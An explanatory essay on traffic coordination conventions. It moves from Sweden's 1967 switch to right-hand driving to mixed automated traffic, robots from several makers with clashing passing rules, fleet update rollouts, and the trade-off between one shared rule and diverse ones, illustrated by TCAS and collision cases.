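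Any lasting benefit from Sweden's 1967 switch to driving on the right may have had little to do with coordination, since Swedish drivers had agreed on a side before the switch too. *The causal effect of wrong-hand drive vehicles on road safety* (Roesel, 2017) estimates that driving on the right reduced Swedish accident risk by about 30%. Nearly all Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, which gave drivers a poor view of the road when they drove on the left. Sweden's switch does show that a country can replace one convention with another without a wave of crashes, if everyone switches together.

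### Why a gradual change would have failed

Suppose Sweden had let drivers switch sides of the road one by one. If a share x of drivers has switched and drivers meet at random, then 2x(1 - x) of their meetings are between drivers on incompatible sides. That is 18% of meetings when a tenth of drivers have switched, 50% when half have, and 18% again when only a tenth have yet to switch.

No driver would want to be the first to switch to the other side of the road. If only 1% had switched, each of them would meet someone on the old side 99% of the time. Drivers gain by switching only after nearly everyone else has, so a voluntary change would never get started.

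A country could still change one region at a time, because drivers can switch sides at a controlled border. Drivers already did this at Sweden's borders with Norway and Finland. Islands can most easily change separately, as Iceland did in 1968. But in a connected road network, each new internal border would need its own arrangements for switching sides.

Waiting also makes a change more expensive. Baldwin reports estimates of 16 million kronor for a change in 1943, 215 million for 1959 and more than 600 million for 1967. Inflation presumably accounts for part of the increase, but Sweden also had far more vehicles and roads to convert.

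### Mixed traffic of people and machines

Automated cars join roads where people already share rules, so they can start above the threshold by adopting those rules. Encounters that the rules do not fully settle are harder, as are new systems that work only between equipped vehicles. Studies of mixed traffic have found several patterns as the share of automated vehicles grows.

*Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025) found that safety violations at a simulated intersection fell by 9.3% when 20% of the vehicles were connected and automated, and by 13.0% when 40% were. Overall performance improved little once that share passed about 60%. An automated car that makes fewer errors in human traffic can help even if no other cars are automated.

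*Hierarchical Multi-Agent MCTS for Safety-Critical Coordination in Mixed-Autonomy Roundabouts* (2025) measured how often two vehicles passed through the same place with too little time between them. The rate was highest in the middle of the transition to automated cars, at 3.7% when 42.8% of the cars were automated. It was about 3.2% at slightly higher shares and only 0.9% once at least two thirds were automated. The pattern resembles the gradual change of sides, but the cause was the difficulty of predicting human drivers, not a clash between two rules.

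Systems that work only when both vehicles are equipped provide little benefit at first. If 25% of vehicles are connected and vehicles meet at random, only about 6% of pairs can exchange messages. *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation* (2026) studied vehicles that share what they see to reduce the risk from road users hidden behind obstacles. With conventional two-way communication, the safety benefit depended on high adoption. An asymmetric design did better at 25% adoption than the conventional one did at 75% to 90%. Designers can therefore sometimes lower the level of adoption a system needs.

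Partial adoption can also be enough in a splitting problem. *Mode 0* (2026) simulated vehicles that had to use separate radio channels for safety messages. Three of the five safety vehicles made their own decisions, while two simpler ones shared a single policy. All five ended up on separate channels and delivered messages about as reliably as a fully upgraded fleet. But they took a median of 300 training episodes to coordinate, compared with 50 for the upgraded fleet, and larger groups of simple vehicles might not have coordinated at all. The more capable vehicles can avoid the channels the others use as long as enough channels are free. In the corridor, an agent can adapt to a left-keeper only if it can identify the left-keeper before choosing a side.

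### Several makers on one road

These studies vary the share of automated vehicles, so they do not measure what happens when several makers choose incompatible tie-breaking rules. The corridor game gives a rough idea. Suppose makers with 95% of all robots choose "keep right" and one maker with the other 5% chooses "keep left". A robot that keeps to the right then has a 95% chance of meeting another that does the same, which is just below the threshold. If robots cannot tell the makers apart, they should all slow down, so one small company can remove the benefit of the rule for everyone else.

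Robots that recognise others from their own maker can recover part of the benefit of a shared rule. Suppose five makers each have a fifth of the robots, and every robot passes those from its own maker at speed but slows for the rest. The average payoff is 0.2 x 1 + 0.8 x 0.5 = 0.6, compared with 0.5 if all robots always slow and 1 if they share a rule. But each robot must recognise makers reliably, since mistaking a robot that keeps to the other side for one of its own kind can cause a crash.

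Updates create the same problem within a single fleet. Software developers often send a new version to a small share of machines first, to limit the harm from hidden errors. But if the update changes the side on which robots pass, almost every robot that the first updated ones meet will still follow the old rule. It is safer to use Sweden's method, which here means installing both rules on every robot, keeping the new one inactive, then stopping the fleet at a set time and restarting it slowly under the new rule. A robot that is offline at that time must check which rule is in force before it moves again.

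### One shared error or many incompatible rules

The main objection to a universal rule is that an error in it can affect everyone who follows it. For example, every aircraft with TCAS version 7.0 had the same weakness in its reversals. If each maker wrote its own rule, one maker's mistake would not affect all vehicles.

This protection causes many failures when the rule breaks a tie. Suppose a shared rule has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes every encounter fail. If half of all agents use one rule and half use another, each with an independent 1% chance of such a flaw, both rules will be flawed in only 1 of 10,000 cases. But if the two rules choose opposite sides, half of all encounters will fail even when neither rule is flawed.

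Diversity is useful when there is a correct answer that one system may miss. For example, two independently built sensors are less likely to overlook the same pedestrian. But when left and right are equally good, choosing independently cannot correct an error and can only create a mismatch. Makers can therefore share the tie-breaking rule and still build different sensors, prediction systems and brakes, much as TCAS and ACAS X coordinate despite running different software.

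The Andrea Doria collision shows why this division is not always clear. The two crews judged the encounter independently and reached different conclusions, so they applied the same rule in incompatible ways. Better sensors help, but systems will still sometimes disagree in borderline cases. Designers can reduce the danger by having vehicles compare their readings before they act, or by choosing rules that lead to compatible moves even when their readings differ.

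A universal rule can also have a flaw. Giving way to the right, for example, fails when four cars arrive together. Designers should test such a rule in simulation and give every vehicle the same exception for when it fails. If each maker adds its own exception, the vehicles will have a new tie to break when the rule fails. A correction can take years to reach everyone. TCAS version 7.1 appeared almost six years after the Überlingen collision, and aircraft with the new version still had to coordinate with aircraft that had the old one.
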